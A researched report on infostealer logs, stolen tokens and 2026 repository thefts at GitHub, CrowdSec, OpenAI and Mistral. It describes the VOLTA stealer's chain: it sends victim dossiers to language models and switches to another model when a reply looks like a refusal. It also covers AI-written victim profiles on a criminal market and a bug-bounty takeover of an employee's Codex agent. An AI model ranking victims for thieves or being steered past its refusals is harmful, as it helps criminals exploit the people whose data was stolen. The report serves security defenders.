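CircleCI runs build pipelines for other companies and stores the secrets those pipelines need. In a January 2023 incident report, it traced a breach to one engineer's laptop. Malware infected the laptop on December 16, 2022, and CircleCI's antivirus software did not detect it. The malware stole the cookie for a single sign-on session that the engineer had opened with two-factor login.

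The attacker, working from another location, used the cookie to pose as the engineer, whose job included generating access tokens for the company's production systems. The attacker explored those systems on December 19 and copied customers' tokens, keys and other secrets on December 22. CircleCI had encrypted this data on disk, but the attacker also extracted encryption keys from a running program. The company began investigating after a customer reported suspicious GitHub activity on December 29, and on January 4 it asked all customers to replace every secret they had stored with it.

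One cookie therefore led to many other companies' secrets within a week. The engineer had followed the login rules, but the cookie was so damaging because of the engineer's level of access.

In 2024, criminals stole data from customers of Snowflake, which hosts large databases for other companies. They logged in to the customers' accounts with usernames and passwords from stealer logs and did not need cookies. Mandiant, the Google-owned security company that investigated, said in June 2024 that it and Snowflake had notified about 165 organisations that might be affected. AT&T, Ticketmaster and Santander were among the victims. Mandiant found no sign that anyone had broken into Snowflake's own systems.

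The affected accounts did not require a second factor, and some of the passwords had been stolen years earlier. The oldest infection that Mandiant connected to the thefts dated from November 2020. About 80% of the accounts the attackers used had appeared in earlier credential leaks. In several cases, the infected computer belonged to a contractor who also used it for games and pirated software.

Two-factor authentication would have stopped most of the Snowflake logins, but it did not protect CircleCI. Stolen passwords can also stay useful for longer than session cookies. A password from 2020 still worked in 2024, whereas a cookie that old would almost certainly have expired, so criminals who rely on cookies have to work quickly.

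Stolen usernames and passwords still work on their own where companies don't require a second authentication step. HEAL Security's *Threat Actors Hacked Global Companies via Leaked Cloud Credentials from Infostealer Infections* describes a criminal known as Zestix who used such logins to get into the cloud storage of about 50 organisations, including some in aviation and defence robotics.

### How many stolen tokens still work

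Okta's study of 5,871 infected machines gives some idea of how many stolen tokens are still usable when they reach other criminals. Okta counted the login tokens for ten companies' services and checked which had passed their expiry date by the sample's release on August 2, 2026. The results for six of them were:

| Service | Login tokens found | Unexpired on August 2 | Share unexpired |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
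| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 94% |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 71% |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 29% |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 73% |
| Notion | 90 | 79 | 88% |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 50% |

Tokens from Google, Microsoft and Amazon give access to far more than AI services. Okta's conclusion that most of the machines held AI-related tokens seems to depend on counting Google's tokens as AI-related. Tokens from companies that mainly sell AI were much rarer.

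OpenAI is missing from the table because its logins mostly use encrypted tokens, which Okta counted separately. An attacker cannot read an encrypted token but may still be able to replay it. Okta found 2,937 of these. It also found 555 ordinary JSON web tokens that probably belonged to AI services. It reports that 1,843 tokens in these two formats had not expired, about half the total if the figure covers only those two groups.

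These percentages are upper limits, because an unexpired token may no longer work if its user has logged out or the provider has cancelled it. The 24 working API keys in the sample are firmer evidence. They were for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter, the last two of which give access to various companies' models.

In late August 2026, Anthropic warned some customers that attackers had copied their Claude sessions and used them to exhaust the customers' allowances. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users' expense* (2026) reports that malware had taken the sessions from the customers' computers and that the attackers needed neither passwords nor two-factor codes. Anthropic signed the customers out and removed their saved payment methods. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Warns Claude Users of Infostealer Malware Infections* lists Vidar, Lumma, StealC and RedLine,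 all widely available, among the stealers involved. According to the notice, quoted in Paganini's *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* (2026), the computers might have been infected for some time, and phones and tablets did not seem to be involved.

### How criminals find the valuable logs

A thief with thousands of logs has to work out which ones are worth using. Russian Market, a leading shop for stolen credentials, offered data from about 30,000 infected computers a month in the first half of 2025, according to the security company Rapid7. Much stolen data also circulates outside the shops. In November 2026 the researcher Jeremiah Fowler found an open database of roughly 2 billion records that included passwords, cookies and session tokens, according to *Open database exposed 2 billion credential records, including session tokens* (Ahmed, 2026).

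Some sellers search their collections on request. Flare studied 470 posts on criminal forums between January 2025 and June 2026 in which sellers offered to find credentials for a particular company, country or type of account. Buyers often complained of invalid and duplicate logins, according to SC Media's *Underground services offer targeted credential searches from infostealer data* (2026). The usual product was a plain list of usernames and passwords, which has limited use against a company that requires a second factor. *The New Era of Initial Access* describes other lookup services that offer active session cookies and accept cryptocurrency without checking the buyer's identity.

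One marketplace, which the security company Hudson Rock described in November 2026, uses an AI model to write a profile of each infected computer, covering who seems to own it, where that person works and which accounts might be valuable. Buyers can search these profiles in ordinary language. Markovic (2026), in *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners*, gives the example "citrix access to healthcare provider" (Citrix is software for connecting to a workplace remotely). Buyers can also filter by location, date, price and type of stealer, and search the cookies separately.

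Prices start at $0.25, although buyers must first deposit at least $100 in cryptocurrency. One $10 listing was for a computer from an eye clinic in Canada, described as probably the one at the reception desk. The log contained 11 saved passwords and 574 cookies.

Hudson Rock found several of the advertised logs in its own database, and some came from computers infected within the previous 24 hours. Cookies that recent are much more dangerous because many would still be valid. The operator claims to have tens of millions of logs, but Hudson Rock has not verified that figure or confirmed any completed sales. Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, Alon Gal, says buyers still have to check the AI-written descriptions.

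Cisco Talos published an analysis of VOLTA, a Windows stealer, on October 31, 2026. VOLTA collects browser passwords and cookies, SSH and cloud keys, and data from Slack. It then compiles a profile of each victim, with details such as home address, employer and Slack workspaces, and sends it to a language model through OpenRouter.

VOLTA instructs an AI model to act as a forensic analyst, using only facts from the file, to rank the victim's assets by how easily a criminal could turn them into money and judge how careful the victim is about security. It sends the request to Claude Opus 4.6 first. If the reply contains a phrase typical of a refusal, it tries Kimi K2 and then Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Hacker News' *New VOLTA Infostealer Uses Claude, Gemini, and Kimi AI to Rank Victims* (2026). The attacker receives the assessment as a Telegram message.

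VOLTA also replays stolen sessions automatically, which gives the thief information that was never stored on the infected computer. It uses the victim's Gmail access to search for receipts from shops and delivery services, which help confirm a home address, and it uses stolen Uber Eats and DoorDash sessions to fetch order histories (Sims, 2026, *Infostealer uses LLMs to compile dossiers on victims*).

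Much of VOLTA's analysis concerns the victim's personal wealth, down to the value of a Roblox account. It is unclear how highly a model following these instructions would rank a login to an AI lab. But the file would include the employer's name and Slack workspaces, and a criminal who recognised them could sell the access. Talos suspects that VOLTA's developer sells or builds copies for customers, who would get this analysis without needing any skill themselves.

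### When a lab engineer is infected by chance

Many people in stealer logs were not deliberately targeted. *Infostealers Doesn't Discriminate* (Bilodeau and Bergeron, 2026), a study of 10,000 logs for Flare, found victims including a director at a large American telecoms company, a hotel's reception computer and another criminal. Wiz found stealers disguised as Roblox and as a cheat for the game Valorant, and took this as a sign that attackers target developers' personal machines. These disguises may instead catch developers only because many of them, or their children, play games.

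If a child installs a game cheat that carries the malware on a PC that an AI lab's engineer also uses for work messages, the engineer's session cookie for the lab may end up in a log made up mostly of school, shopping and games accounts.

Until recently, the number of stolen credentials on the market gave the lab some protection. SOCRadar's *The AI Agent Credential Crisis* (2026) counted more than 3.1 million stolen credential records tied to OpenAI in stealer logs from 2025. Presumably nearly all belonged to customers, and a buyer looking for an employee would have had to sort through them. Searching by employer makes employees much easier to find. According to BagheeraAltered's *Cybercrime forums now sell victims' profiles, not just their passwords* (2026), the listings that Hudson Rock examined included a defence contractor's household computer and a government employee's family workstation.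 A buyer could look for an AI lab's staff in the same way.

The buyer's access then depends on the age of the log and on the lab's checks. A lab that accepts logins only from company laptops would refuse the cookie, and an old log may contain nothing that still works. With a fresh log, the buyer may have a few hours or days before the session expires. The lab can watch the same markets and cancel the session first, as some companies do. Gal says many services do not monitor infections properly or cancel stolen sessions promptly.

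## From a stolen token to copied code repositories

A criminal who buys a log from an engineer's computer may get a working GitHub token without knowing what it gives access to. The criminal first has to test the token and find out which repositories it can read, then copies them and usually searches the copies for more secrets. Malware can do all of this within minutes of an infection, while a criminal working by hand may take weeks.

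### What each stage leaves in the logs

The thief's program can test the token by sending GitHub one request to identify the account it belongs to. If the token works, GitHub returns the account's name and, for its older type of token, a list of permissions. Code editors, coding assistants and engineers' own scripts send the same request all day. The employer usually has no record of these requests because they concern the engineer's account rather than the company's repositories.

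The thief then requests a list of the repositories the token can read. GitHub returns up to 100 at a time, with their names and the dates they last changed, so a list of 3,800 takes 38 requests. A company on GitHub's enterprise plan can log these requests, but according to GitHub's documentation it has to turn this logging on. Even then, the entries look much like those produced by an internal search tool.

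GitHub's *Security alert* (2022) describes attackers who used stolen OAuth tokens to copy private repositories from selected organisations. An OAuth token lets an application act for the user who granted it. Users had granted these tokens to Heroku and Travis CI, two services that developers connect to GitHub. The attackers listed the organisations of most affected users, picked the ones that interested them, then listed those organisations' private repositories and copied some of them. One victim was npm, which GitHub owns.

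Developers call copying a repository "cloning." By default, a clone contains the repository's full history, including any passwords since deleted from the files. A thief clones repositories the same way an engineer does when setting up a new laptop.

On the enterprise plan, GitHub's audit log of an organisation's activity records the account, repository and time of each clone. According to its documentation, GitHub keeps these clone records for only seven days, compared with 180 days for most other events, so a company that wants to look further back has to export them to its own systems. The log also leaves out the IP addresses that connections came from unless the company has turned that setting on.

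An investigator can learn almost nothing from a single clone. A burst of several hundred clones from an account that normally uses ten repositories is much more suspicious, but backups and security scanners cause bursts too. Theft is especially hard to spot among the activity of build pipelines because they clone repositories all day, often from rented machines whose addresses keep changing.

After the GitHub breach of May 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026) advised companies to check their pipeline logs for unexpected cloning, particularly by accounts that programs use. It also listed unauthorised administrative actions, changes to login settings and suspicious code changes, but a thief who only wants to read the code will leave none of these three signs.

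The thief searches the copied repository for secrets on their own computer, so the search leaves no trace in the victim's logs. Free tools can search a repository's whole history for anything that looks like a key, and some test whether each key still works. The victim's first chance to notice comes when someone uses one of these secrets, and the evidence is then in a different system's logs.

GitHub discovered the 2022 theft when someone used an AWS key to get into npm's production systems. GitHub believed the attackers had found the key in the private npm repositories they had copied. The key may have let them read the packages npm stored with AWS, which the original OAuth token could not have done. GitHub found no sign that they had altered any packages.

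The chain can also start with a secret unrelated to GitHub. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes how attackers used a leaked, unrevoked master key, the administrator's credential for a LiteLLM server, to steal GitHub tokens and hijack a release pipeline. They then published a malicious package on PyPI that stole credentials from the people who installed it.

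### GitHub and the poisoned Nx Console extension

GitHub keeps its own internal code on GitHub. On May 18, 2026, it detected that an attacker had compromised an employee's device through a poisoned extension for the VS Code editor. Alexis Wales, GitHub's security chief, identified the extension as Nx Console, which lets developers use the Nx build tools from inside the editor. Attackers had poisoned the same build tools in August 2025.

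The malicious version, 18.95.0, was available for about 18 minutes. Nx Console has 2.2 million installs, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub, Grafana Labs breaches traced back to TanStack supply chain compromise*. Automatic updates can deliver a malicious version to many users even in that short time. The article traces both this breach and one at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, to the TanStack attack a week earlier. Presumably the attackers used credentials from that attack to publish the extension.

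The extension stole secrets and developer credentials. Help Net Security reports that the attackers then used them to move through build pipelines and copy around 3,800 private repositories. Using the pipelines may help explain how they copied so many. A pipeline's credentials can often give access to more repositories than one engineer needs, and a pipeline that clones a lot of code attracts little attention.

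The figure of 3,800 came from the attackers. GitHub's first public account, dated May 20, called it "directionally consistent" with the investigation so far, which is weaker than confirming it. The account is quoted here from *Unauthorized access to GitHub's internal repositories* (2026), a notice from the software company WSO2 to its customers. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security later stated the figure of about 3,800 as fact, but it was probably relying on GitHub. The Centre described the contents as proprietary source code and internal configuration data.

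TeamPCP claimed the breach publicly. The group also allegedly offered the code for sale, according to Wiz's *teampcp claims breach of internal github repositories*.

Wales (2026) reports in *調査報告* ("investigation report"), a post on GitHub's Japanese blog, that GitHub believed the attackers had copied only its internal repositories. The company had no evidence that they had affected customer information stored outside those repositories, including customers' own repositories on GitHub. Customer repositories mattered most to people outside the company because they contain the private code of a large part of the software industry.

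However, some of the internal repositories contained customer information, such as excerpts from conversations with GitHub's support staff. GitHub promised to contact any customers it found were affected. The assessment was also only two days old when GitHub first published it, and staff were still going through the logs. GitHub said it would publish a fuller report after the investigation.

GitHub removed the malicious extension, isolated the device and spent Monday and Tuesday replacing important secrets, starting with those that could do the most damage. On May 26 it announced that it was also replacing the signing key for GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition that customers run on their own machines. These servers use the key to check that an update comes from GitHub, so a thief with the key could sign a fake update. Wales described the replacement as a precaution and wrote that every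 copy of the software on GitHub's site was valid.

Although the change was a precaution, every administrator of such a server had to install the new public key by hand, or later updates would fail. GitHub also warned that security updates for the product might become more frequent over the following months. It did not say why, but one likely reason is that it was trying to find flaws in the stolen code before anyone else did.

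The 18-minute window limited how many computers received the extension, but not the loss at a company that had received it. An infostealer can copy a token in seconds, and the token keeps working after the bad version is gone.

### CrowdSec and the former employee's account

CrowdSec is a French security company that makes an open-source program for detecting attacks on servers. Its losses came from the same TanStack attack that led to code thefts at OpenAI and Mistral AI, but the company took almost four months to find out.

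On May 22, 2026, an attacker copied about 170 of CrowdSec's private repositories with an OAuth token from the GitHub account of an employee who had just left. CrowdSec believes the TanStack attack had infected his laptop. The company had already removed his other access but kept his GitHub account open so he could finish some work, according to The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026). CrowdSec removed the account on May 25, still unaware of the theft.

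The code appeared on an online forum on September 16, and a French website that tracks data leaks alerted CrowdSec. When CrowdSec investigated, the token no longer existed and had left no trace in the GitHub logs it could check. GitHub's seven-day limit on cloning records could explain the missing trace, although CrowdSec did not give a reason. GitHub's support staff traced the token's history and, according to CrowdSec, confirmed that TanStack was the source.

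There is less evidence for the first step than for the copying. CrowdSec has not said which malicious package reached the former employee's laptop, or when, and it did not publish GitHub's findings. It checked its current developers' machines and found them clean.

CrowdSec's account of the contents changed within a day. In its first statement, on September 17, CrowdSec (2026) wrote that no client data, names or logins had leaked. On September 18 it said the code contained the email addresses of 83 users, which its data scientists had kept for a study of how people used the product. It also contained the names and email addresses of 51 potential investors from 2020, with notes on their investments. Private repositories often contain files like these, and a company in its first day of searching can easily miss them. (The two statements also seem to disagree on the number of repositories, but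 the 300 in the first one includes more than 130 that were already public.)

The attacker, or someone else who had obtained the code, apparently also searched it for secrets. As far as CrowdSec could tell, only one credential in the code still worked from outside, an AWS notification service key that could only send messages to a single channel. Someone tried it on August 17, a month before the leak became public, and got no further. At npm in 2022, an attacker had used a key from copied code to get into production systems. CrowdSec avoided a similar breach mainly because its one working key could do so little.

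CrowdSec says that nobody used the account to change code or reach its databases, and that its other cloud systems showed no suspicious activity. TechTarget's *CrowdSec breach exposes security blind spots in developer access* (2026) concludes that disabling someone's corporate login is not enough if developer tokens keep working. That is good advice, but CrowdSec had knowingly made an exception for this account, for a reason many managers would accept, and the exception happened to cover the eleven days in question.

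Meta, a much larger company, had a similar loss that autumn. In October, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach* that hackers had used stolen credentials to take source code and personal data from Meta's GitHub repositories. Most of the 1,500 people affected were Meta employees in the United States, and the company offered them credit monitoring.

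### How lifetime and reach change the loss

A token's lifetime and the number of repositories it can read place different limits on what a thief can take. The numbers in the following example are illustrative and do not come from any of the cases above.

Suppose an infostealer takes a token that can read 800 repositories, and the thief can copy 200 an hour. The thief then gets 200 repositories for each hour the token still works after copying starts, up to all 800. The table compares a worm that starts copying half an hour after the theft with a criminal who starts after a day and another who starts after 11 days.

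| Repositories readable | Time until the token expires | Lost if copying starts after 30 minutes | After 1 day | After 11 days |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 800 | 90 days | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 800 | 7 days | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| 800 | 8 hours | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| 800 | 1 hour | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 90 days | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 1 hour | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Cutting the token's lifetime from 90 days to seven stops only the slowest thief. The worm needs just four hours to copy everything, so the token has to expire before it finishes to reduce its haul. Even with a one-hour lifetime, the worm still gets 100 repositories. Cutting the number of repositories the token can access from 800 to 20 reduces the loss from all three thieves, regardless of their speed, but does not eliminate it.

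The thief copied CrowdSec's repositories 11 days after the TanStack attack. If the token was stolen on the day of the attack, a seven-day expiry would have prevented the loss, provided that the thief had no refresh token. A refresh token would have let the thief keep getting new access tokens until the refresh token itself expired.

Repositories also differ in value, which the example doesn't account for. A token with read access to a single repository looks very limited in this table, but at OpenAI that repository could be the monorepo, which holds most of the company's code.

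### Reaching OpenAI's code through an employee's ChatGPT account

Three Hacktron researchers took over OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 and reached that monorepo through them. They used flaws in OpenAI's forum and login system, and no malware ran on any employee's device, but the case shows what an attacker could open from an employee's account.

The researchers were Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, known online as rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob. In *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), they write that they opened a pull request in the monorepo using the Codex coding agent of an employee who had connected it to the company's GitHub. They chose a harmless change to prove their access without learning anything sensitive. GitHub numbers a repository's pull requests and issues in sequence, so the pull request's number, 1,186,742, gives some idea of the monorepo's size.

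The work took less than 72 hours from the first discovery to the repository. On July 25 it went as follows, in UTC:

- Between 05:00 and 06:00, the researchers gained control of the forum.
- Between 08:00 and 10:00, they sent a first report to OpenAI through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws.
- Between 13:30 and 15:30, they took over an employee's account and opened the pull request. They then added this to their report, contacted people they knew at OpenAI and stopped testing.
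- At 22:49, OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed the problem on its side, about 14 hours after the first report.

*Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the researchers used Anthropic's Claude models to help find the flaws and spent less than $3,000 on AI tokens. This excludes their time and skill, which would have cost far more. OpenAI paid them a $6,500 bounty. It said the payment was for the flaw on its own side and that its programme excluded testing of the forum, which another company hosts.

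The value of what they had reached is less certain. Sources told the Wall Street Journal that the repository contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets", according to *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI has said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories. Both could be true, since a repository with most of a lab's code can contain important methods even if the most closely guarded ones are elsewhere. The researchers deliberately did not look inside, so their test cannot show how valuable the contents were.

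It also doesn't show that a thief could have copied the whole monorepo this way. A stolen GitHub token lets a thief clone repositories directly to their own computer. Someone who controls only the employee's Codex has to get the code out through the assistant, which is probably slower and might limit how much it returns. But the thief could also have the assistant search for a few useful files, which may be worth more than thousands of unsorted repositories.

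The connection would also complicate the investigation. When an assistant reads code through an employee's account, the request normally reaches GitHub from the assistant's servers, no matter who typed the instructions. GitHub's logs would then show an approved application doing what the employee had authorised. To tell the thief from the employee, investigators would need the ChatGPT account's records, such as where each login came from and what the user asked for.

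The possible loss went beyond code. rootxharsh and colleagues point out that people also connect ChatGPT and Codex to Slack and email. They did not test those connections at OpenAI, but a thief who used them could search an employee's messages for passwords and keys, as an attacker would search a copied repository.

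## The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Mistral

Malware had reached OpenAI twice before the Hacktron researchers opened their pull request in July 2026. In March it ran in one of the company's build pipelines, and in May it infected two employees' computers. The May attack also hit Mistral, and within days someone was offering to sell what they called Mistral's internal code for $25,000.

### The Axios incident in OpenAI's signing pipeline

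Axios, a JavaScript library that programs use to send requests over the web, has more than 100 million downloads a week, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. In late March 2026, attackers took over the npm account of one of its lead maintainers and published poisoned versions, which stayed on npm for about three hours, according to CPO Magazine. These versions installed a remote access trojan, malware that lets an attacker control a computer from elsewhere. Security experts attribute the attack to North Korean hackers, so OpenAI's two incidents that spring probably had different culprits.

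On March 31, one of OpenAI's pipelines downloaded and ran one of these versions without any employee installing it. The pipeline was used to sign OpenAI's Mac applications, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). It had access to a code-signing certificate, which a company uses to mark an application as its own, and to OpenAI's credentials for notarization, an Apple check that a Mac application normally has to pass before the system will open it. The certificate and credentials covered the ChatGPT desktop application, the Codex application, the Codex command-line tool and the Atlas browser. A thief with both could have tried to pass off malware as a new version of ChatGPT.

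OpenAI traced the incident to two mistakes in the pipeline's configuration. The pipeline referred to an outside component by a floating tag, a label that can point to different code over time, instead of an exact version. LiteLLM's pipeline had run the poisoned Trivy for much the same reason earlier that month. OpenAI had also not set a minimum release age, which makes a package manager ignore versions published too recently. A one-day minimum would have blocked the packages, which were available for three hours.

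The malware had a chance to take the certificate, but OpenAI concluded that it probably did not send the certificate out. A pipeline may load a certificate only when a step needs it, so malware that finishes earlier finds nothing to take. OpenAI based its conclusion on this kind of timing and on "other mitigating factors", but it did not describe those factors or publish the sequence of events, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning. The type of malware is a reason for some doubt, since a trojan that keeps running could wait until the certificate is loaded. Despite its conclusion, OpenAI treated the certificate as stolen and replaced it.

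There is firmer evidence that nobody misused the exposed credentials. OpenAI reviewed every notarization made with them and found nothing unexpected. A thief could still have signed a fake application without submitting it to Apple, but Macs would block it by default.

### Two employees' devices in May

The malicious TanStack packages appeared on npm on May 11, 41 days after the Axios incident. On May 13, OpenAI disclosed that the attack had affected two employee devices in its corporate environment and that it had seen unauthorised access to a "limited subset" of its internal repositories, to which the two employees had access. OpenAI said the attackers took "limited credential material" from these repositories and that no other information or code was affected.

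OpenAI did not explain how the attackers got from the devices to the repositories. SecurityWeek reports that the attackers also stole credentials from the devices themselves, which OpenAI did not mention in its statement. The theft is very likely, because Mini Shai-Hulud steals GitHub tokens.

The repositories contained the signing certificates for OpenAI's iOS, macOS and Windows applications and, according to the company's answers to customers' questions, its Android applications. OpenAI says the certificates were "impacted", which could mean that the attackers copied them or only that they were in a repository the attackers had opened. SecurityWeek goes further and calls them stolen. It would also help to know whether the certificates were encrypted, because some development teams keep encrypted certificates in a repository and store the password elsewhere, so that a thief would need both.

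This exposure was wider than the one in March, when the pipeline had access only to a certificate for Mac applications. The macOS certificate in the May repositories presumably replaced that one, since OpenAI had planned to revoke the old certificate on May 8, three days before the TanStack attack.

After the Axios incident, OpenAI had begun phasing in stricter settings, including a minimum release age, but they had not yet reached these two devices. OpenAI says the new settings would have prevented the download. This is plausible because outsiders had spotted the malicious versions within minutes, so a minimum age of one day would probably have been enough. OpenAI also mentions new software that validates where packages come from, but this might not have helped because the TanStack packages carried valid provenance attestations.

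### What "no evidence" means

OpenAI says it confirmed that only limited credential material left the repositories. Beyond that, it says only that it found no evidence that the attackers had accessed user data, compromised production systems or intellectual property, altered software, misused the stolen credentials, returned later or signed malware in its name. OpenAI answers "No" to a question about whether the attack compromised products or user data, but then explains only that it has found no evidence of this.

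CrowdSec had code stolen in May 2026, but in August the company could truthfully have said that it had no evidence of the theft.

OpenAI was in a much better position to know what had been taken. It disclosed the attack within two days, and GitHub's enterprise plan keeps cloning records for seven, so investigators could probably still see what the two employees' accounts had copied. OpenAI also hired an outside forensics firm, cancelled sessions and replaced the credentials in the affected repositories. The old credentials should therefore no longer have worked for a thief who waited eleven days, as CrowdSec's did. The finding that only credentials left the repositories also fits the malware, which collects secrets and does not need to keep the surrounding code.

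Two days is a short time in which to rule out later misuse, and any stolen credential the investigators did not know about could have remained valid after the clean-up. OpenAI did not quantify "limited". Because most of its code is in a single monorepo, even a short list of affected repositories could include a lot of code. If no code was affected, as OpenAI said, then the monorepo was not copied, but the company did not publish the forensics firm's findings with its statement.

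### One developer's device at Mistral

Mistral (2026) published security advisory MAI-2026-002 about its incident on May 12 and last updated it on May 14, when it closed the investigation. The company found that one affected developer device was "involved" and attributed the poisoned versions of its software development kits (SDKs) to an automated worm. Customers install these SDKs so that their programs can use Mistral's models.

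On npm, the attackers published three malicious versions each of the main kit and the editions for Microsoft's and Google's clouds. These were available from 22:45 UTC on May 11 to 01:53 on May 12, according to GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026), a copy of a notice that Mistral published on GitHub. The first appeared less than three and a half hours after the first poisoned TanStack package. One malicious version of the Python kit appeared on PyPI between midnight and 01:00 UTC on May 12 and was gone by 04:00.

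The malicious code in the npm versions could not run because their setup script pointed to a file that did not exist. Customers who installed these versions lost nothing through them, and the notice that GitLab copied rates the impact as nil. Mistral still recommends removing the packages.

The Python version worked, but only on Linux, where it started a background process that collected credentials. It would not have affected most office laptops, which run Windows or macOS. But Linux is standard on servers, in build pipelines and on the machines that train AI models, and these systems often hold more powerful credentials than a laptop does. Mistral's advisory does not include an estimate of how many customers ran the package.

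It is also unclear how much of the attack on Mistral was automated. The broken npm packages look like the work of a worm that copied itself badly. The Python package is harder to explain that way, which fits Semgrep's view that the attackers probably targeted Mistral directly. The difference affects what they might have taken, because a worm collects the secrets it was written to find, while a person with a developer's login can search for anything that seems worth selling.

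Mistral wrote in the GitHub notice that it had "no indication" that anyone had compromised its infrastructure. The final advisory makes the stronger claim that there was "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure". Mistral did not publish findings to support this claim or define "global infrastructure", and neither text mentions the company's internal repositories.

### The offer of 450 repositories

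Days after the attack, someone using the TeamPCP name offered to sell Mistral's internal code on a hacking forum. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* describes a roughly 5 GB archive of about 450 repositories. The seller said it covered training, fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a particular use), benchmarking, the software that runs finished models, and future projects. The seller asked for $25,000 and said only one buyer would get the files. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the price was negotiable and Mistral itself could buy the files. If nobody bought them within a week, the seller would publish everything for free.

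In a statement to the security news site BleepingComputer, quoted by TechRadar, Mistral confirmed that the attackers had compromised a codebase management system and briefly contaminated some of its SDK packages. It said that the affected data was not part of its core code repositories, and that the attackers had not compromised its hosted services, the user data it manages or its research and testing environments. The advisory had disclosed the poisoned packages but not the break-in to the codebase management system.

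The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a company can have hundreds of repositories that it does not regard as core. Hackread printed 24 file names from the listing. Many, such as "mistral-lawyer-internal", "kyc-doc-agent" and "website-v3", suggest customer projects, demonstrations or office tools. Others, including "mistral-inference-internal" and "mistral-finetune-internal", sound closer to Mistral's main work. Those two may overlap with public code, because Mistral already publishes open-source tools called mistral-inference and mistral-finetune.

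Non-core code can still be sensitive. The repository name "pfizer-rfp-2025" suggests a bid for work at the drug company Pfizer, since "RFP" usually stands for "request for proposals". If the repository is genuine, it could contain confidential business documents, which Mistral's assurance about user data might not cover.

The seller published no samples or technical proof, and told buyers to check its identity through TeamPCP's earlier activity, including an attack involving Lightning AI, which makes tools for training models. The file names prove little by themselves, because someone with a stolen GitHub token and enough access could list 450 repositories in five requests without copying any code. The claimed size is plausible, averaging about 11 MB per repository. TechNadu's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* also described the claims as unverified.

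However, Mistral confirmed a break-in to the kind of system that would hold such files, and TeamPCP's claim later that month about GitHub's repositories was consistent with GitHub's own investigation. The attackers therefore probably copied at least some of Mistral's repositories. The figure of 450 and the description of the contents come only from the seller, although TechRadar's summary reports the theft of 450 repositories as fact.

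### What happened to the files after May

Whether anyone paid the $25,000 is unknown. On September 17, a new listing titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code" appeared on a criminal forum, as Baba Aissa reported in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (2026). Mistral denied any intrusion into its systems. A few days later, Amir reported in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (2026) that the code on sale looked a lot like the material from May.

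If Amir is right, the seller would not have needed a second break-in, so Mistral's denial of a new intrusion could be accurate. Someone would also still have had a copy to sell four months later, despite what the first seller had promised about a single buyer. Neither the denial nor a resemblance between the two offers establishes whether the old files are genuine.

The TeamPCP name is also weak evidence of who has the files. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, describes the group as a "peer community of individually-skilled actors" in Krebs on Security's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026). Its members shared a chat server with people from other criminal groups, including a broker who sells stolen data on forums. In May, after its worm's code had become public, TeamPCP offered a $1,000 prize for the largest supply chain attack using the worm and said it would buy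 any useful access contestants obtained.

Australian police arrested two alleged members of TeamPCP on August 26, three weeks before the second Mistral listing. Police estimate that the group stole at least 300 GB of data and compromised more than 1,000 organisations (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). The 5 GB advertised as Mistral's would be less than 2% of that data. Police seized the suspects' devices, but this does not remove copies that other people hold.

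Other people probably hold some of the group's data. TeamPCP gave other gangs access to it in return for a share of any ransoms, according to Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026). One of them, ShinyHunters, extorted victims without paying TeamPCP its share. Larsen estimates that TeamPCP made only a few tens of thousands of dollars, in which case a $25,000 sale would have been a large part of its income. That estimate may be low, because one of the arrested men is charged with dealing in criminal proceeds worth $100,000 or more, according to Otto's *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (2026).

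An analyst from Google's subsidiary Mandiant infiltrated TeamPCP in March and was inside the group throughout the May attacks, with a view of the server where it stored stolen credentials, according to Mon Guide Finance. Google asked providers such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft to cancel the credentials, then sent several hundred warnings to victims. Google may know more about the thefts from OpenAI and Mistral than either company has published. Some stolen credentials may also have gone unused because Google had them cancelled in time, so even a victim that responded slowly might find no evidence of misuse.

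### The two disclosures compared

| | OpenAI, May 2026 | Mistral, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | TanStack attack, through two employee devices | TanStack attack, with one developer device involved |
| Access | A "limited subset" of internal repositories | A codebase management system and the publishing of its SDK packages |
| Loss the company confirmed | "Limited credential material" | Data outside its core repositories, amount not given |
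| Loss the attackers claimed | No public claim reported | About 450 repositories, 5 GB |
| Company's assurances | No other code affected; no evidence of access to customer data | Hosted services, user data and research environments not compromised |
| Unknowns | Which repositories and credentials; whether the attackers copied the signing keys | Whether the files are genuine; who has them; what counts as "core" |

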